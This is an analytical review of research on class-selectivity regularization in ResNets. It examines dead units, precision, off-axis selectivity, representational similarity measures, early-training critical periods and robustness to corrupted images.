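Accuracy could also fall because the regularizer kills units. Dead units can't recover, so a network with many of them is effectively smaller.

A positive α could silence units because the regularizer rewards a unit for responding less to every class except its preferred one, which pushes most of its responses towards zero. This push gets stronger as the responses shrink. For mean responses of 3 and 1, the derivative of the selectivity index with respect to the smaller mean is −0.375, but for 0.03 and 0.01 it is −37.5. A unit with weak responses can therefore get an update large enough to silence it.

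In ResNet-20, the share of dead units rose roughly in proportion to α. Dead units score 0 on the selectivity index, which also explains why the network's mean index stopped rising steadily at large α. When Leavitt and Morcos left dead units out of the average, the relationship between α and the mean index became more consistent.

To test whether dead units caused the loss of accuracy, they retrained ResNet-20 with leaky ReLUs. A leaky ReLU multiplies negative sums by a slope, here between 0.0001 and 0.5, instead of replacing them with zero. Some gradient always gets through, so a unit can recover. The leaky ReLUs eliminated dead units, but accuracy still collapsed as α increased. The steepest slope helped a little at large α.

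This test changed how selectivity was measured as well as the number of dead units. The index doesn't work with the negative activations that leaky ReLUs produce, so Leavitt and Morcos first subtracted each unit's minimum activation, which makes the index depend partly on the unit's single lowest response. ResNet-18 provides cleaner evidence because it lost accuracy from α = 0.1 onwards, but had almost no dead units until α reached 30, and never more than 3 percent.

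### Do units score high by staying silent?

A unit can also get a high index without dying if it stays silent on nearly every image and responds weakly to a few from one class. Such a unit would pass very little information to later layers. Leavitt and Morcos call this activation minimization and checked for it by measuring the share of test images that produced any response in each unit.

In ResNet-18, almost every unit responded to almost every image. Units that were inactive on at least half of the images made up more than 10 percent of the network only at α = 10 and above, and accuracy had already fallen by more than 4 points at much lower values of α. ResNet-20 developed more of these units as α increased, but at α = 0.7 most of its units still responded to over 80 percent of images, and accuracy had already fallen by about 5 points.

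These results rule out widespread silence as the cause of the early losses, but not near-silence, because any response above zero counts, even at a single position in the feature map. Suppose a CIFAR-10 unit responds with 10 to ten of the 1,000 cat images in the test set and with 0.01 to every other image. Its mean response is about 0.11 to cats and 0.01 to the other classes, which gives an index of 0.83. The unit doesn't count as silent, but it responds to 99 percent of the cats exactly as it does to the other classes.

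### Checking the index against precision

Precision is better at exposing such units. It is the share of the N images that most strongly activate a unit that belong to the most common class among them. Leavitt and Morcos set N to the number of test images per class, which is 1,000 for CIFAR-10 and 50 for Tiny ImageNet. A unit can then score 1 only if it responds more strongly to every image of one class than to any other image. With ten classes, the lowest possible precision is 0.1.

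A unit that responds to ten cat images and to nothing else has an index of 1, because its mean response to cats is small but positive and its mean response to the other classes is exactly zero. The 1,000 images with the highest responses are those ten cats plus 990 others tied at zero. If the program breaks the ties at random, about 98 of the 990 will also be cats, because cats make up about a tenth of the remaining images. The precision is then about 108/1,000, or 0.11, barely above the minimum.

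If the index rose with α mainly through gaming of this kind, precision would not rise with it. In ResNet-18, both rose consistently. In ResNet-20, both rose at small α, but at larger values precision no longer followed the index reliably. Mutual information between a unit's activation and the class changed much as precision did in both networks. So at small α, where accuracy first falls, units became more informative about their preferred class. Gaming probably matters in ResNet-20 at large α, where silent units are also more common.

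Even in ResNet-18, the index overstates how specialised the units became. At the strongest settings, the mean index approached 1, but mean precision was only about 0.4, judging from the plots. On average, about 20 of the 50 images that activated a unit most strongly came from a single class. This is far above chance with 200 classes, but too low for the units to be reliable class detectors.

### Do units get stuck with their first preference?

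A unit starts training with random weights, so its first preferred class is arbitrary. Rewarding selectivity from the start might keep the unit selective for that class, even if the network would perform better if the unit preferred another.

Leavitt and Morcos found that practically every unit changed its preferred class at least once during training, whatever the value of α. In ResNet-18, units changed less often once α reached 0.3. At 0.1 and 0.2, they changed about as often as without the regularizer, but accuracy was already lower. In ResNet-20, there was no clear relationship between α and the number of changes. Units getting locked into their preferred classes might therefore contribute to ResNet-18's losses at larger α, but this can't explain its losses at 0.1 and 0.2.

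They also raised α gradually from zero to its full value over the first five epochs, so that units could become selective for a class before the regularization became strong. Accuracy still fell, but by less. They attribute part of the drop to the regularizer forcing networks into poor solutions early in training.

Leavitt and Morcos call this improvement slight, but it may be substantial at large α. In their plot for ResNet-18, accuracy at α = 5 appears to stay above 40 percent with the gradual start, versus about 25 percent without it. If so, much of the drop in accuracy at α = 5 comes from how the pressure is applied. In their other runs, they kept α constant throughout training. Ranadive and colleagues point out this limitation and address it by varying α between epochs.

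### Is selectivity itself the cause?

Leavitt and Morcos conclude that selectivity isn't sufficient for good performance, and their results support this, since highly selective networks can classify badly. But the results don't establish that selectivity itself lowers accuracy. With a positive α, training optimizes for both classification and selectivity, and a network can lose accuracy just from trading one goal off against the other.

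If the reward for selectivity is large enough, a network that guesses can have a lower total loss than one that classifies accurately. At α = 3, a ResNet-20 that classified every training image correctly with near-certainty and kept the usual mean index of 0.22 would have a total loss of about 0 − 3 × 0.22 = −0.66. A ResNet-20 that guessed evenly among the ten classes but had perfectly selective hidden units would have a slightly lower loss, 2.3 − 3 × 1 = −0.7. The guessing network's advantage grows as α rises above 3, which is consistent with ResNet-20 getting only 30 percent right at α = 5.

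The same calculation explains some of the asymmetry between raising and lowering selectivity. An index of 0.22 can rise by 0.78 but fall by only 0.22. An α of 2 and an α of −2 are equally strong per unit of selectivity, but the total reward available for sacrificing accuracy is over three times as large with the positive α. With a penalty, α would have to reach about −10 before a network that guesses and has no selectivity could match the ordinary one.

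The results at small α are therefore more informative. At α = 0.1, becoming perfectly selective could lower ResNet-18's loss by at most 0.065, too little to overwhelm the classification task. Accuracy still fell significantly at 0.1 and rose significantly at −0.1. If adding any second goal lowered accuracy, it would have fallen in both cases, so the direction of the push must matter.

However, a positive α also rewards units for responding erratically to images of the same class, because chance inflates the minibatch estimate of the selectivity index. This could harm accuracy even if the units' true selectivity stayed the same.

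Adding a constant to a unit's responses lowers its index without losing information. Subtracting a constant raises the index, but the ReLU then turns the weaker responses into zeros, erasing the differences between them. For example, subtracting 2 from responses of 1, 2 and 5 leaves 0, 0 and 3 after the ReLU, so later layers can no longer distinguish the first two. This loss of information could cause the damage.

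The experiments with d′, which accounts for the spread of a unit's responses, help with both concerns. Erratic responses lower d′, and subtracting a constant doesn't change it unless the ReLU then sets some responses to zero. Rewarding d′ still lowered accuracy rapidly in ResNet-18 and ResNet-20. This is the best evidence that the damage isn't specific to the selectivity index, but it isn't decisive. Because d′ has no upper limit, a network can keep lowering its loss by increasing d′ even as its classification gets worse.

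Slow training is a less likely explanation for the accuracy lost under weaker rewards for selectivity. At α = 0.7, ResNet-20 was already about 5 points less accurate, but it didn't take clearly longer than usual to approach its best accuracy. With stronger rewards, training often slowed or became erratic, and the fixed training schedule may have reduced accuracy further.

Forcing single units to specialise therefore probably does some harm, but we can learn little about selectivity from the collapse at large α. A better test would raise selectivity in another way, such as with gates that assign each filter to particular classes, and compare the accuracy of networks with the same mean index. If accuracy depended on the method used, the cause of the harm would be this regularizer rather than selective units.

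## Does the network hide its selectivity in combinations of units?

To some extent it probably does, at least near the output. The penalty lowers the selectivity of single units, but each layer passes on the activity of all its units together, and a weighted sum of unselective units can be highly selective. Class selectivity found in such a combination, and not in any single unit, is called off-axis selectivity. (The axes are those of activation space, where each unit's activation is one coordinate.)

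Leavitt and Morcos tested for this in two ways and concluded that the penalty suppresses selectivity in general. Their results rule out the simplest form of hiding, in which the network keeps the same representation but rotates it. The results don't show how much class information the hidden layers lost.

### How a rotation can hide selectivity

Suppose one unit responds with 3 to every cat and with 0 to everything else, so its selectivity index is 1. A second unit tracks brightness. Its responses range from 3 to 15 and average 9 in every class, so its index is 0. Now replace the two units with their sum and difference:

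A = brightness + cat

B = brightness − cat

Unit A averages 12 for cats and 9 for every other class, so its index is 3/21, or 0.14. Unit B averages 6 for cats and 9 for the others, which gives an index of 0.02 with ten classes. The pair's mean index has fallen from 0.5 to 0.08. Yet the weighted sum A − B equals 6 for every cat and 0 for everything else, so its index is 1.

Apart from a constant factor, which doesn't affect the index, taking the sum and difference rotates the activations by 45 degrees. The next layer can easily undo the rotation because its units compute weighted sums too. A penalty on single units would reward this change even though the network could still detect cats perfectly. (The rotation isn't entirely free, because the ReLU acts on each unit separately and so may make the axes of single units privileged, meaning that the network favours them over arbitrary rotations.)

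Recovering hidden selectivity always requires subtracting some units' responses from others', as in A − B. Activations after a ReLU are never negative, so a weighted sum with only positive weights can't have a higher selectivity index than the most selective unit in it.

### Comparing whole layers

If the penalty only rotated a layer's activations, the layer would still contain the same weighted sums as before. Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) can check for this. One runs the same images through two networks and looks for a weighted sum of units in one layer and a weighted sum in the other that correlate as strongly as possible. One then looks for the next best pair, uncorrelated with the first, and so on:

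ρᵢ = max corr(X wᵢ, Y vᵢ)

X and Y hold the two layers' activations, with one row per image and one column per unit. The weights are wᵢ and vᵢ. If Y is a rotation of X, every correlation ρᵢ is 1. Leavitt and Morcos's distance is 1 minus a weighted average of these correlations, so it is 0 when they all equal 1.

Networks trained with identical settings but different random seeds never match perfectly, so the distances need a baseline. Leavitt and Morcos trained 20 networks at each α, which gave them 190 distances between pairs of regularized networks with the same α. They compared these with the 400 distances (20 × 20) between a regularized network and an ordinary one. If the penalty only rotated the activations, the two sets of distances should be similar.

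Regularized networks were further from ordinary networks than from each other. The difference grew with the strength of the penalty, and was statistically significant at every α tested in ResNet-20 and at every α except −0.1 in ResNet-18.

However, Leavitt and Morcos don't report the 190 distances between pairs of ordinary networks. If the penalty makes networks more alike, a regularized network could be further from an ordinary one than from other networks regularized the same way simply because ordinary networks vary more.

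It is also unclear whether their distance ignores rotations. Plain CCA does, but they used a variant called projection-weighted CCA. *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues, 2019) lists this variant as sensitive to rotation, while *Hidden Activations are not Enough I* (2026) counts it among the measures that ignore every invertible linear change, including rotations.

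The formula for the weights explains the disagreement. The weight of the i-th correlation is

cᵢ = Σⱼ |⟨hᵢ, xⱼ⟩|

where hᵢ is the i-th weighted sum, X wᵢ, and xⱼ is the activity of unit j. A pattern confined to one unit might get a weight of 1. Spread evenly over 16 units, the same pattern overlaps with each by a quarter, so its weight is 4. A rotation can therefore change the weights. This makes no difference when one layer is an exact rotation of the other, because every correlation is then 1 and so is any weighted average of them. But real networks match imperfectly, and a rotation can then change the distance. Repeating the test with plain CCA would remove the doubt, as would centered kernel alignment, a measure that Kornblith and colleagues introduced and that does ignore rotations.

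Even a reliable increase in distance would only show that the two layers represent images differently, not that one of them has lost selectivity. A network could replace its usual features with others that are just as selective in combination. The variant also gives more weight to agreement along high-variance directions, as *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) points out. A change in how a layer represents brightness could therefore affect the distance more than the loss of a weak but selective combination.

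### Searching for the most selective combinations

The second test measures selectivity more directly. For each layer, Leavitt and Morcos searched for the set of weighted sums with the highest selectivity. If A is the matrix of activations, the search looks for a matrix W that minimises

loss = 1 − SI(AW), subject to WᵀW = I

Each column of AW is a weighted sum of the original units. The constraint makes W orthonormal, so the new axes stay at right angles and keep their length, and W can only rotate or reflect the activations. Without the constraint, the search would point every axis in the most selective direction. In the example with cats and brightness, the search should undo the rotation and raise the mean index from 0.08 back to 0.5.

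As with leaky ReLUs, they first subtracted each column's minimum, because weighted sums can be negative. They fitted W on validation images and measured selectivity on test images, separately for every layer, copy and value of α.

They call the result an upper bound on the selectivity recoverable from the layer. In both ResNet-18 and ResNet-20, this bound fell as the penalty got stronger, which shouldn't have happened if the penalty had only rotated the activations. The bound stayed above the selectivity of single units throughout. The size of that gap is uncertain because the scale of their ResNet-18 plot ends at 0.2, but they give the network's ordinary single-unit selectivity as 0.35.

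In the last two convolutional layers, the upper bound hardly changed with α. Leavitt and Morcos suggest that these layers may be protected from the penalty because they are near the output. This is plausible, because the output layer computes each class score as a weighted sum of the units in the layer before it. In an accurate network, these weighted sums must therefore favour the right class, even if the single units are unselective. To the extent that the penalty lowered single-unit selectivity in these layers, combinations of units did remain selective.

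In earlier layers, the falling upper bound is better evidence of lost selectivity than the CCA distances are. But it isn't a strict upper bound, because the true maximum could be higher than the value the search found. The search ran for at most 3,500 steps and may have missed the best rotation, especially in layers with 512 units, where a rotation has about 131,000 free parameters.

The average over all axes can also fall without the network losing any useful class directions. Take a layer of 64 units in a network with ten classes. Suppose the best rotation finds ten perfectly selective axes, one per class, and the other 54 have an index of 0.2. If the penalty only reduces the index of those 54 to zero, the mean falls from 0.33 to 0.16, but each class still has a perfectly selective axis.

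Subtracting the minimum also causes a problem here, because the single lowest response can greatly reduce the index. Suppose a weighted sum has bell-shaped responses and averages one standard deviation higher for cats than for other classes. The lowest of 10,000 responses will be almost four standard deviations below the average for the other classes. After the subtraction, the mean is about 5 for cats and 4 for the other classes, so the index is only 0.11. A single image with an even lower response would reduce it further.

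The denominator could instead use absolute values, as in *Feature contamination* (2024), which studies networks whose units can have negative activations. But this can greatly overstate selectivity. If the preferred class averages 0.01 and the comparison mean is −0.01, the index is 1, no matter how much the responses vary. A measure based on differences would suit weighted sums better. One could compute d′ for each sum, or train a linear classifier on each hidden layer and compare its accuracy between regularized and ordinary networks.

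The subtraction also complicates the comparison with single units. Leavitt and Morcos describe it only for the weighted sums. Subtracting a positive minimum raises the selectivity index, so if they didn't also do this for single units, some of the gap between the weighted sums and single units could come from the subtraction rather than off-axis selectivity.

### The added-constant loophole

Training can also lower the index without rotating anything, by adding a constant to all of a unit's activations. With mean responses of a and b and a constant k, the index is

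SI = (a − b) / (a + b + 2k)

Adding 10 to class means of 3 and 1 lowers the index from 0.5 to 0.08, even though the difference between the means stays the same.

Gale and colleagues demonstrated this weakness of the index with made-up data. They constructed a unit that responded strongly to all ten classes, but 0.1 more to one than to the rest. Its index was only 0.06, although all of its highest responses came from that class, which gives a precision of 1. They were criticising the index as a measure and didn't test networks trained to lower it. Nobody appears to have measured how much this weakness contributes to the regularizer's effect, so the rest of this argument is based on the formula.

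The regularizer rewards added constants. For small k, the index changes at a rate of −2(a − b) / (a + b)². This rate is negative for any unit with some selectivity, and is −0.25 for means of 3 and 1. Batch normalization makes it easy for a network to add a constant, because it adds a learned constant to each unit just before the ReLU.

A constant added *after* the ReLU shifts every response equally, so it leaves precision, mutual information and d′ unchanged. It doesn't affect the CCA distance either, because adding a constant doesn't change correlations, and *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (2023) lists the projection-weighted variant as invariant to such shifts. The projection test removes the constant by subtracting each column's minimum. The table compares this loophole with a pure rotation.

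| Result of penalizing selectivity | Could a rotation alone explain it? | Could a constant after the ReLU alone explain it? |
|---|---|---|
| Lower index in single units | Yes | Yes |
| Lower precision and mutual information in single units | Yes | No |
| Larger CCA distance from ordinary networks | No, except through the weights | No |
| Lower upper bound in the projection test | No, if the search works | No |

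A combination of the two fails as well, because the projection test should undo both.

However, batch normalization adds its constant *before* the ReLU, which can change which responses the ReLU sets to zero. Suppose a feature map has just two positions, and the inputs to the ReLU are 5 and −5 for cats and 0 and 0 for other images. After the ReLU, cats give 5 and 0, which average 2.5, and other images average 0, so the index is 1. If batch normalization first adds 10, cats give 15 and 5, and other images give 10 and 10. Both average 10, so the index is 0 and the averages don't distinguish cats from other images.

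The feature map still contains the cat signal, and the next layer receives the whole map. A unit there can recover the 5 and 0 by subtracting 10 and applying its own ReLU. But the index, precision, mutual information and d′ all use the average, and both of Leavitt and Morcos's tests also take a single number per unit and image. So adding a constant before the ReLU could, in principle, contribute to every result in the table without the network losing any class information.

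The ReLUs must still have been setting many responses to zero, at least in some layers. If every unit added a constant so large that its ReLU never produced a zero, the network would compute only a weighted sum of the input pixels. It would then classify CIFAR-10 far less accurately than ResNet-20 did, even when ResNet-20's mean index was close to zero.

Counting how often the ReLUs output zero at each negative α would show how much the penalty relies on this loophole. Leavitt and Morcos published a related count for networks trained to be *more* selective, but it covers whole feature maps, so it would miss a change at individual positions.

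## At what point in training does selectivity matter?

Selectivity seems to matter most in the first epoch, but the evidence comes from a penalty strong enough to disrupt early training in other ways. Leavitt and Morcos mostly kept α constant during training, so their experiments can't show whether a network never needs selective units or needs them only briefly. Ranadive and colleagues measured selectivity while training ResNet-50 on ImageNet, and switched the regularizer on and off at different epochs. They concluded that the selective units in the early and middle layers of a trained network are left over from the first few epochs, when the network needed them.

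### Selectivity jumps, then recedes

They trained ten copies of ResNet-50 for 90 epochs and computed the selectivity index after each epoch. In the first three of the network's four modules, selectivity jumped during the first epoch, fell quickly over the next few and then slowly approached a stable level. In a run with minibatches of 128 images, where an epoch takes about 10,000 updates, selectivity had already risen after 2,000. In the last module, selectivity behaved roughly as they had expected, rising quickly and then levelling off, as accuracy does.

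In two smaller networks, ResNet-18 and ResNet-34, the jump appeared only in the last two modules. The final levels were similar in all three networks: about 0.7 in the last module, 0.4 in the third, and 0.2 to 0.3 in the first two.

Some of these values could be due to chance, because Ranadive and colleagues had only 50 validation images per class. With 1,000 classes, a unit whose responses are exponentially distributed and unrelated to class will still have an index of about 0.2. If the unit responds to only a random tenth of the images, its index will be about 0.6. A short phase in which units respond to fewer images could therefore look like a jump in selectivity. Real units' responses probably vary less, because each is an average over a feature map. Recomputing the index with shuffled class labels would show how much of the jump is due to chance.

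No one appears to have repeated these measurements. The closest later studies track other kinds of selectivity and describe more gradual changes. *IRIS* (2026) examines units that respond to edges at a particular angle in a vision transformer trained to match images with captions. The first layers developed this selectivity very early in training and kept it, while the deeper layers gradually lost it. In *TopK Language Models* (2025), the most specialised neurons of a language model became more specialised as training continued. Neither network was an image classifier, so these results don't contradict a brief jump in *class* selectivity.

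### Removing selective units at different epochs

Ranadive and colleagues then tested whether the network relies more on selective units during the jump. At various epochs, they ablated more and more units in one module, either in order from most to least selective or in random order. A network is much less accurate after one epoch than after 90, so they rescaled each epoch's accuracies to run from 0 to 100. They summarised each ablation run by the area under its accuracy curve, which is smaller if accuracy falls sooner.

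In the first and third modules, removing the most selective units did more damage in early epochs than in later ones. This pattern was less clear in the second module. Random ablation did about the same damage throughout training.

However, random ablation did more damage than selective ablation at every epoch in these three modules, so the most selective units mattered less than typical ones even during the jump. In the last module, the selective units mattered more throughout. The early increase in damage might not reflect a special role for selectivity. If nearly all units are selective during the jump, the most selective ones may differ less from the rest, so removing them first would be more like removing units at random.

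### Suppressing selectivity at different epochs

The regularizer provides a more direct test. Ranadive and colleagues applied it to the first three modules but not to the last, because they already knew that selectivity matters there. Most of these runs lasted 20 epochs.

| α | Modules regularized | When the regularizer was on | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | First three | From epoch 0 or epoch 5 | Little different from ordinary training |
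| −5 | First three | From epoch 0 | Worse than when started at epoch 5 |
| −10 or −20 | First three | From epoch 0 | Much worse than when started at epoch 5 |
| −20 | First three | From epoch 5 | Almost the same as ordinary training |
| −20 | First three | First four epochs only | Recovered by about epoch 20 |
| 10 or 20 | First three | First four epochs only | Much worse than ordinary training |
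| 1 or 5 | All four | First four epochs, or one epoch only | Worse than ordinary training |

Applying the penalty from the start with α at −20 prevented the jump in selectivity and lowered both training and validation accuracy. The lower training accuracy shows that the network was learning less, not just generalising worse. When Ranadive and colleagues instead introduced the penalty at each epoch from 1 to 5, the networks performed about as well as an unregularised one. If early selectivity is necessary for learning, it is necessary only during the first epoch.

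Raising selectivity early didn't help either. With α at 10 or 20, the selectivity index in the regularized modules approached 1 and exceeded that of the last module, which is normally higher. Ranadive and colleagues infer that an ordinary network learns roughly the right amount of selectivity. These results fit that view, but they also fit a simpler one, that any strong extra goal in the first epochs interferes with learning.

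Ranadive and colleagues counted how many of the network's predictions fell in its five most frequently predicted classes. Both raising and lowering selectivity made the network predict those classes too often in the first few epochs. The researchers suggest that a network without selective units has difficulty learning at first and so overfits to a few classes. But a network that has learned less might also have less balanced predictions, so the imbalance could be a symptom of slow learning rather than a cause.

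Suppression from epoch 0 also did more harm than suppression from epoch 5 in ResNet-18 and ResNet-34, although the first two modules of those networks never had the jump. The harm therefore can't depend on preventing a jump in every early layer. It might come from preventing the jump in the third module. Regularizing only the first two modules of ResNet-18 would test this. If accuracy still fell, the penalty must also do harm in some other way.

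### Why might early layers become selective?

Ranadive and colleagues propose that a network is close to linear at the start of training. A stack of linear layers can compute only what a single linear layer can, so the late layers would add little to what the early ones compute. All layers would learn crude class signals together, with the late layers reusing those from the early layers. ResNets make this reuse easy because their skip connections add each block's input to its output, which carries early signals forward. As the network becomes less linear, the late layers would learn better features, and the early layers would no longer need to be selective.

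Their evidence is that early and late layers represent images similarly at first. They measured this with centered kernel alignment (CKA), the measure from Kornblith and colleagues. If X and Y hold the activations of two layers, with one row per image and each column's mean subtracted, the linear version of CKA is

CKA(X, Y) = ‖XᵀY‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖)

where ‖ ‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. CKA is 1 if the layers differ only by a rotation and an overall change of scale, and 0 if no unit in one layer correlates with any unit in the other. In ResNet-50, the CKA between the first module and the last was high for the first few epochs and then fell to a low level. The other pairs of modules showed a similar trend.

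High CKA is weak evidence that a network is linear, though. Non-linear layers can leave CKA high, and a linear layer can lower it by stretching some directions more than others. *Deconfounded Representation Similarity for Comparison of Neural Networks* (2022) reports a CKA of 0.99 between random networks, compared with 0.95 between a pretrained ResNet and a fine-tuned one. Random networks score high because images with similar pixels tend to produce similar activations even without training. The same effect could make a network's layers look alike early in training, and CKA would then fall as the layers learned different features.

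Another known bias in CKA can't explain the fall. *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) shows that uncorrected CKA overstates similarity when layers have many more activations than there are images, but that ratio stays the same throughout training.

Better evidence for early simplicity comes from Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues (2019), in *SGD on Neural Networks Learns Functions of Increasing Complexity*. They measured how much of a network's success a linear classifier could explain:

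explained part = I(F; Y) − I(F; Y | L)

Here I(F; Y) is the mutual information between the network's prediction F and the true label Y, and I(F; Y | L) is the information F still gives about Y when the linear classifier's prediction L is known. One task was to tell the first five CIFAR-10 classes from the last five. When the network had just matched the best linear classifier, a linear classifier explained 80 percent of the network's information about the label. An equally informative random classifier would have explained only 31 percent.

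This result concerns the network's predictions on two-class tasks, not its hidden units. Nakkiran and colleagues also stress that the network may be far from linear even when its predictions largely match a linear classifier's. So their work makes it plausible that ResNet-50 starts with crude solutions, but not that its late layers reuse class signals from its early ones.

The smaller networks are a problem for the proposed account. ResNet-18 and ResNet-34 have fewer non-linear layers than ResNet-50, so one would expect them to be at least as close to linear at the start, yet their first two modules showed no jump. Ranadive and colleagues suggest that the jump is weaker in these networks because they have fewer layers and far fewer units per layer, but don't explain how this fits with near-linearity.

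If the account is right, it explains why selectivity appears, but not why training suffers without it. A network could presumably do without a crude shortcut it soon abandons. Ranadive and colleagues acknowledge they don't know the mechanism. One could look for it by ablating selective units in the first module after one epoch and checking whether the last module becomes less selective, as it should if it reuses those units' signals.

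### Is the first epoch a critical period?

Ranadive and colleagues call the early phase a critical period. The term comes from biology, where it means a window in which a temporary deficit causes permanent impairment. Achille, Rovere and Soatto (2017), in *Critical Learning Periods in Deep Networks*, found such windows in neural networks. They trained a network on blurred CIFAR-10 images, then on sharp ones for 160 more epochs. If the blur lasted beyond the first 40 to 60 epochs, the final error was up to three times as high as normal. But networks recovered quickly from training on upside-down images or with permuted labels.

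By this definition, suppressing selectivity for four epochs didn't reveal a critical period. The network caught up by about epoch 20, so the suppression seems to have delayed learning rather than caused lasting damage. It caught up despite having four fewer epochs of ordinary training than the comparison network, whereas Achille and colleagues gave their impaired networks as many normal epochs as their control.

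This evidence has two gaps. Matching accuracy at epoch 20 of a 90-epoch schedule doesn't guarantee the same final accuracy, and four epochs of suppressed selectivity may be too few to do permanent damage. *Critical Learning Periods for Multisensory Integration in Deep Networks* (2022) reports that impairment is greater with longer deficits and in deeper networks. Settling the matter would require suppressing selectivity for different lengths of time, such as 5, 10, 20 and 40 epochs, and then completing training without the penalty.

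The first epochs have a lasting effect if the penalty stays on. Ranadive and colleagues trained two networks for 60 epochs with α at −20, one penalized from epoch 0 and the other from epoch 5. Both networks had the same loss function from epoch 5 onwards, but the first never caught up with the second. Suppressing selectivity early seems to leave a network in a poor state that it can escape only once the penalty is removed.

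The effects of other regularizers also depend on timing. In *Time Matters in Regularizing Deep Networks*, Golatkar, Achille and Soatto (2019) trained networks on CIFAR-10 for 200 epochs. Removing weight decay after about 100 epochs did not reduce accuracy, but introducing it only at epoch 50 raised the test error from 5 to 7 percent. Late changes to the regularizer still moved the weights, but did not improve accuracy. Suppressing selectivity late could therefore be harmless partly because of how networks behave late in training, whatever the regularizer. This is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because the selectivity penalty was already harmless from epoch 1, far earlier than the windows found for weight decay or blur.

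### Do the smaller experiments disagree?

The studies mostly agree when α is similar, although ResNet-18's accuracy gain from a constant α of −1 may seem to conflict with the claim that early selectivity is essential. On ImageNet, an α of −1 made little difference regardless of when the penalty started, while −5 from epoch 0 did some harm. Values of −10 and −20 did clear harm, but only when the penalty started at epoch 0. In Leavitt and Morcos's ResNet-18, accuracy fell below the baseline once α was more negative than about −3.5.

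Ranadive and colleagues emphasize that their network tolerated an α of −20 from epoch 5, although much weaker penalties had harmed the smaller networks. But the experiments differed in more than timing. Leavitt and Morcos penalized every hidden layer, including the last ones, where selectivity matters most. Ranadive and colleagues didn't penalize the last module, which probably explains part of their network's greater tolerance.

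Leavitt and Morcos tried raising the regularizer's strength gradually over the first five epochs, both when penalizing selectivity and when rewarding it. If early suppression were limiting their networks, the gradual increase should have helped, but the results were similar to those with a constant penalty. However, five epochs of ResNet-18 training contained only about 110 weight updates, compared with about 5,000 in one ImageNet epoch, so the penalty may have reached full strength before any comparable jump in selectivity. Nobody appears to have tracked selectivity over time in those smaller experiments.

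### Is the penalty too strong at the start?

An untrained network that guesses evenly among 1,000 classes has a cross-entropy of ln 1,000, or about 6.9. If its mean selectivity index is 0.3, an α of −20 adds 6 to the loss. Eliminating selectivity would reduce the loss almost as much as learning to classify every training image perfectly. The actual penalty could be larger, because minibatches of 256 images greatly overstate selectivity when there are 1,000 classes. If the index were estimated at 0.7, the penalty would be 14, about twice the cross-entropy.

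The size of the penalty can't be the full explanation. By epoch 5, the cross-entropy has fallen, so the same α is even stronger relative to it, yet it does little harm. This is plausibly because the network has already learned useful features and can keep them while lowering the index in other ways, such as adding constants to its units' responses. At epoch 0, it has no such features, and making all responses more uniform may be much easier than learning to classify. On this view, the first epoch is important because the network is learning its first useful features, whether or not their selectivity matters.

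The results at different values of α can't separate these explanations, because a more negative α both removes more selectivity and interferes more with learning. If the penalty at α = −1 removed most of the early jump without lowering accuracy, then the jump wasn't necessary for that accuracy. But Ranadive and colleagues relate accuracy to α, not to the size of the jump.

A better control would apply the same penalty from epoch 0 but compute the index with randomly shuffled labels. The penalty would then discourage selectivity for arbitrary groups of images instead of selectivity for real classes. If accuracy fell just as much, the harm would come from strongly penalizing uneven responses, and there would be little reason to think that *class* selectivity has a special role in early training. On ImageNet, this test would need much larger minibatches, because most classes in a minibatch of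 256 appear only once, so shuffling their labels would hardly change the penalty.

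## How does selectivity affect robustness to corrupted and to adversarial images?

Networks with less selective units do better on corrupted images, while networks with more selective units appear to do better under adversarial attack. Leavitt and Morcos reported both results in *Linking average- and worst-case perturbation robustness via class selectivity and dimensionality* (2020), which they revised in 2021. A shorter first version described the same pattern and called the relationship causal. The result for corrupted images is fairly solid, although selectivity may not explain it. The result for attacks is much less certain, because the stronger of the two attacks could change each pixel by only about a sixteenth of its stated limit.

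The two results concern different kinds of robustness. Average-case robustness is accuracy on images degraded by ordinary corruptions, such as noise or blur, that don't depend on the network. Worst-case robustness is accuracy on images that an adversary has altered slightly, after computing which change is most likely to cause an error.

### Corrupted images

Leavitt and Morcos trained networks on clean images and tested them on two existing benchmarks of corrupted images, Tiny ImageNet-C and CIFAR-10-C. Tiny ImageNet-C has 15 kinds of corruption, including several types of noise and blur, weather effects such as fog and snow, and digital changes such as lower contrast and heavy JPEG compression. Each kind comes in five severities, which gives 75 tests to average over. CIFAR-10-C is built the same way with 19 kinds of corruption.

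Training ResNet-18 to be less selective (α = −2) raised its average accuracy on Tiny ImageNet-C from 13.5 percent with ordinary training to 17 percent. Its accuracy rose on all 15 corruptions. ResNet-50 improved on 14 of the 15, and ResNet-20 on 14 of the 19 corruptions in CIFAR-10-C. Raising selectivity made networks more vulnerable to corruption.

The result for ResNet-20 is the weakest of the three. If each of the 19 corruptions were an independent coin flip, 14 or more would come up heads about 3 percent of the time. But the corruptions aren't independent, since a network that handles one type of blur better will probably handle the others better too. Chance is not a realistic explanation for the ResNet-18 result.

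### Is it just better accuracy on clean images?

A network that classifies clean images better usually classifies corrupted ones better too. This matters because Leavitt and Morcos had already found that a mild penalty on selectivity raises ResNet-18's clean accuracy from 51.6 percent to as much as 53.6 percent.

To control for this, Leavitt and Morcos divided each network's accuracy on corrupted images by its accuracy on clean ones. By our rough calculation, this ratio for ResNet-18 is 13.5/51.6, or 26 percent, with ordinary training and at least 17/53.6, or 32 percent, at α = −2, so the less selective network keeps a larger share of its accuracy. ResNet-20's clean accuracy never rose when selectivity fell, so better clean accuracy can't explain its gains on corrupted images.

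The ratio is less useful for highly selective networks. In ResNet-18, these networks seemed to keep a larger share of their accuracy than ordinary ones, but Leavitt and Morcos attribute this to a floor effect rather than to any protection against corruption. Random guessing among 200 classes is right 0.5 percent of the time whether or not the images are corrupted, so corruption can only slightly lower the accuracy of a network that is already close to guessing. For example, a network that gets 2 percent of clean images and 1 percent of corrupted images right has a ratio of 50 percent, even though it gets nearly every image wrong.

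The corrupted images in Tiny ImageNet-C come from different photographs than the clean test images, which may explain some of the drop from 51.6 to 13.5 percent. This shouldn't favour one value of α over another by much, but it means the ratio doesn't isolate the damage done by corruption.

Comparing networks with equal clean accuracy would remove the need to divide by it. ResNet-18 trained at α = −3 is about as accurate on clean images as ResNet-18 with ordinary training, but its mean selectivity is only a third as high. If it is also clearly better on corrupted images, clean accuracy doesn't explain the improvement.

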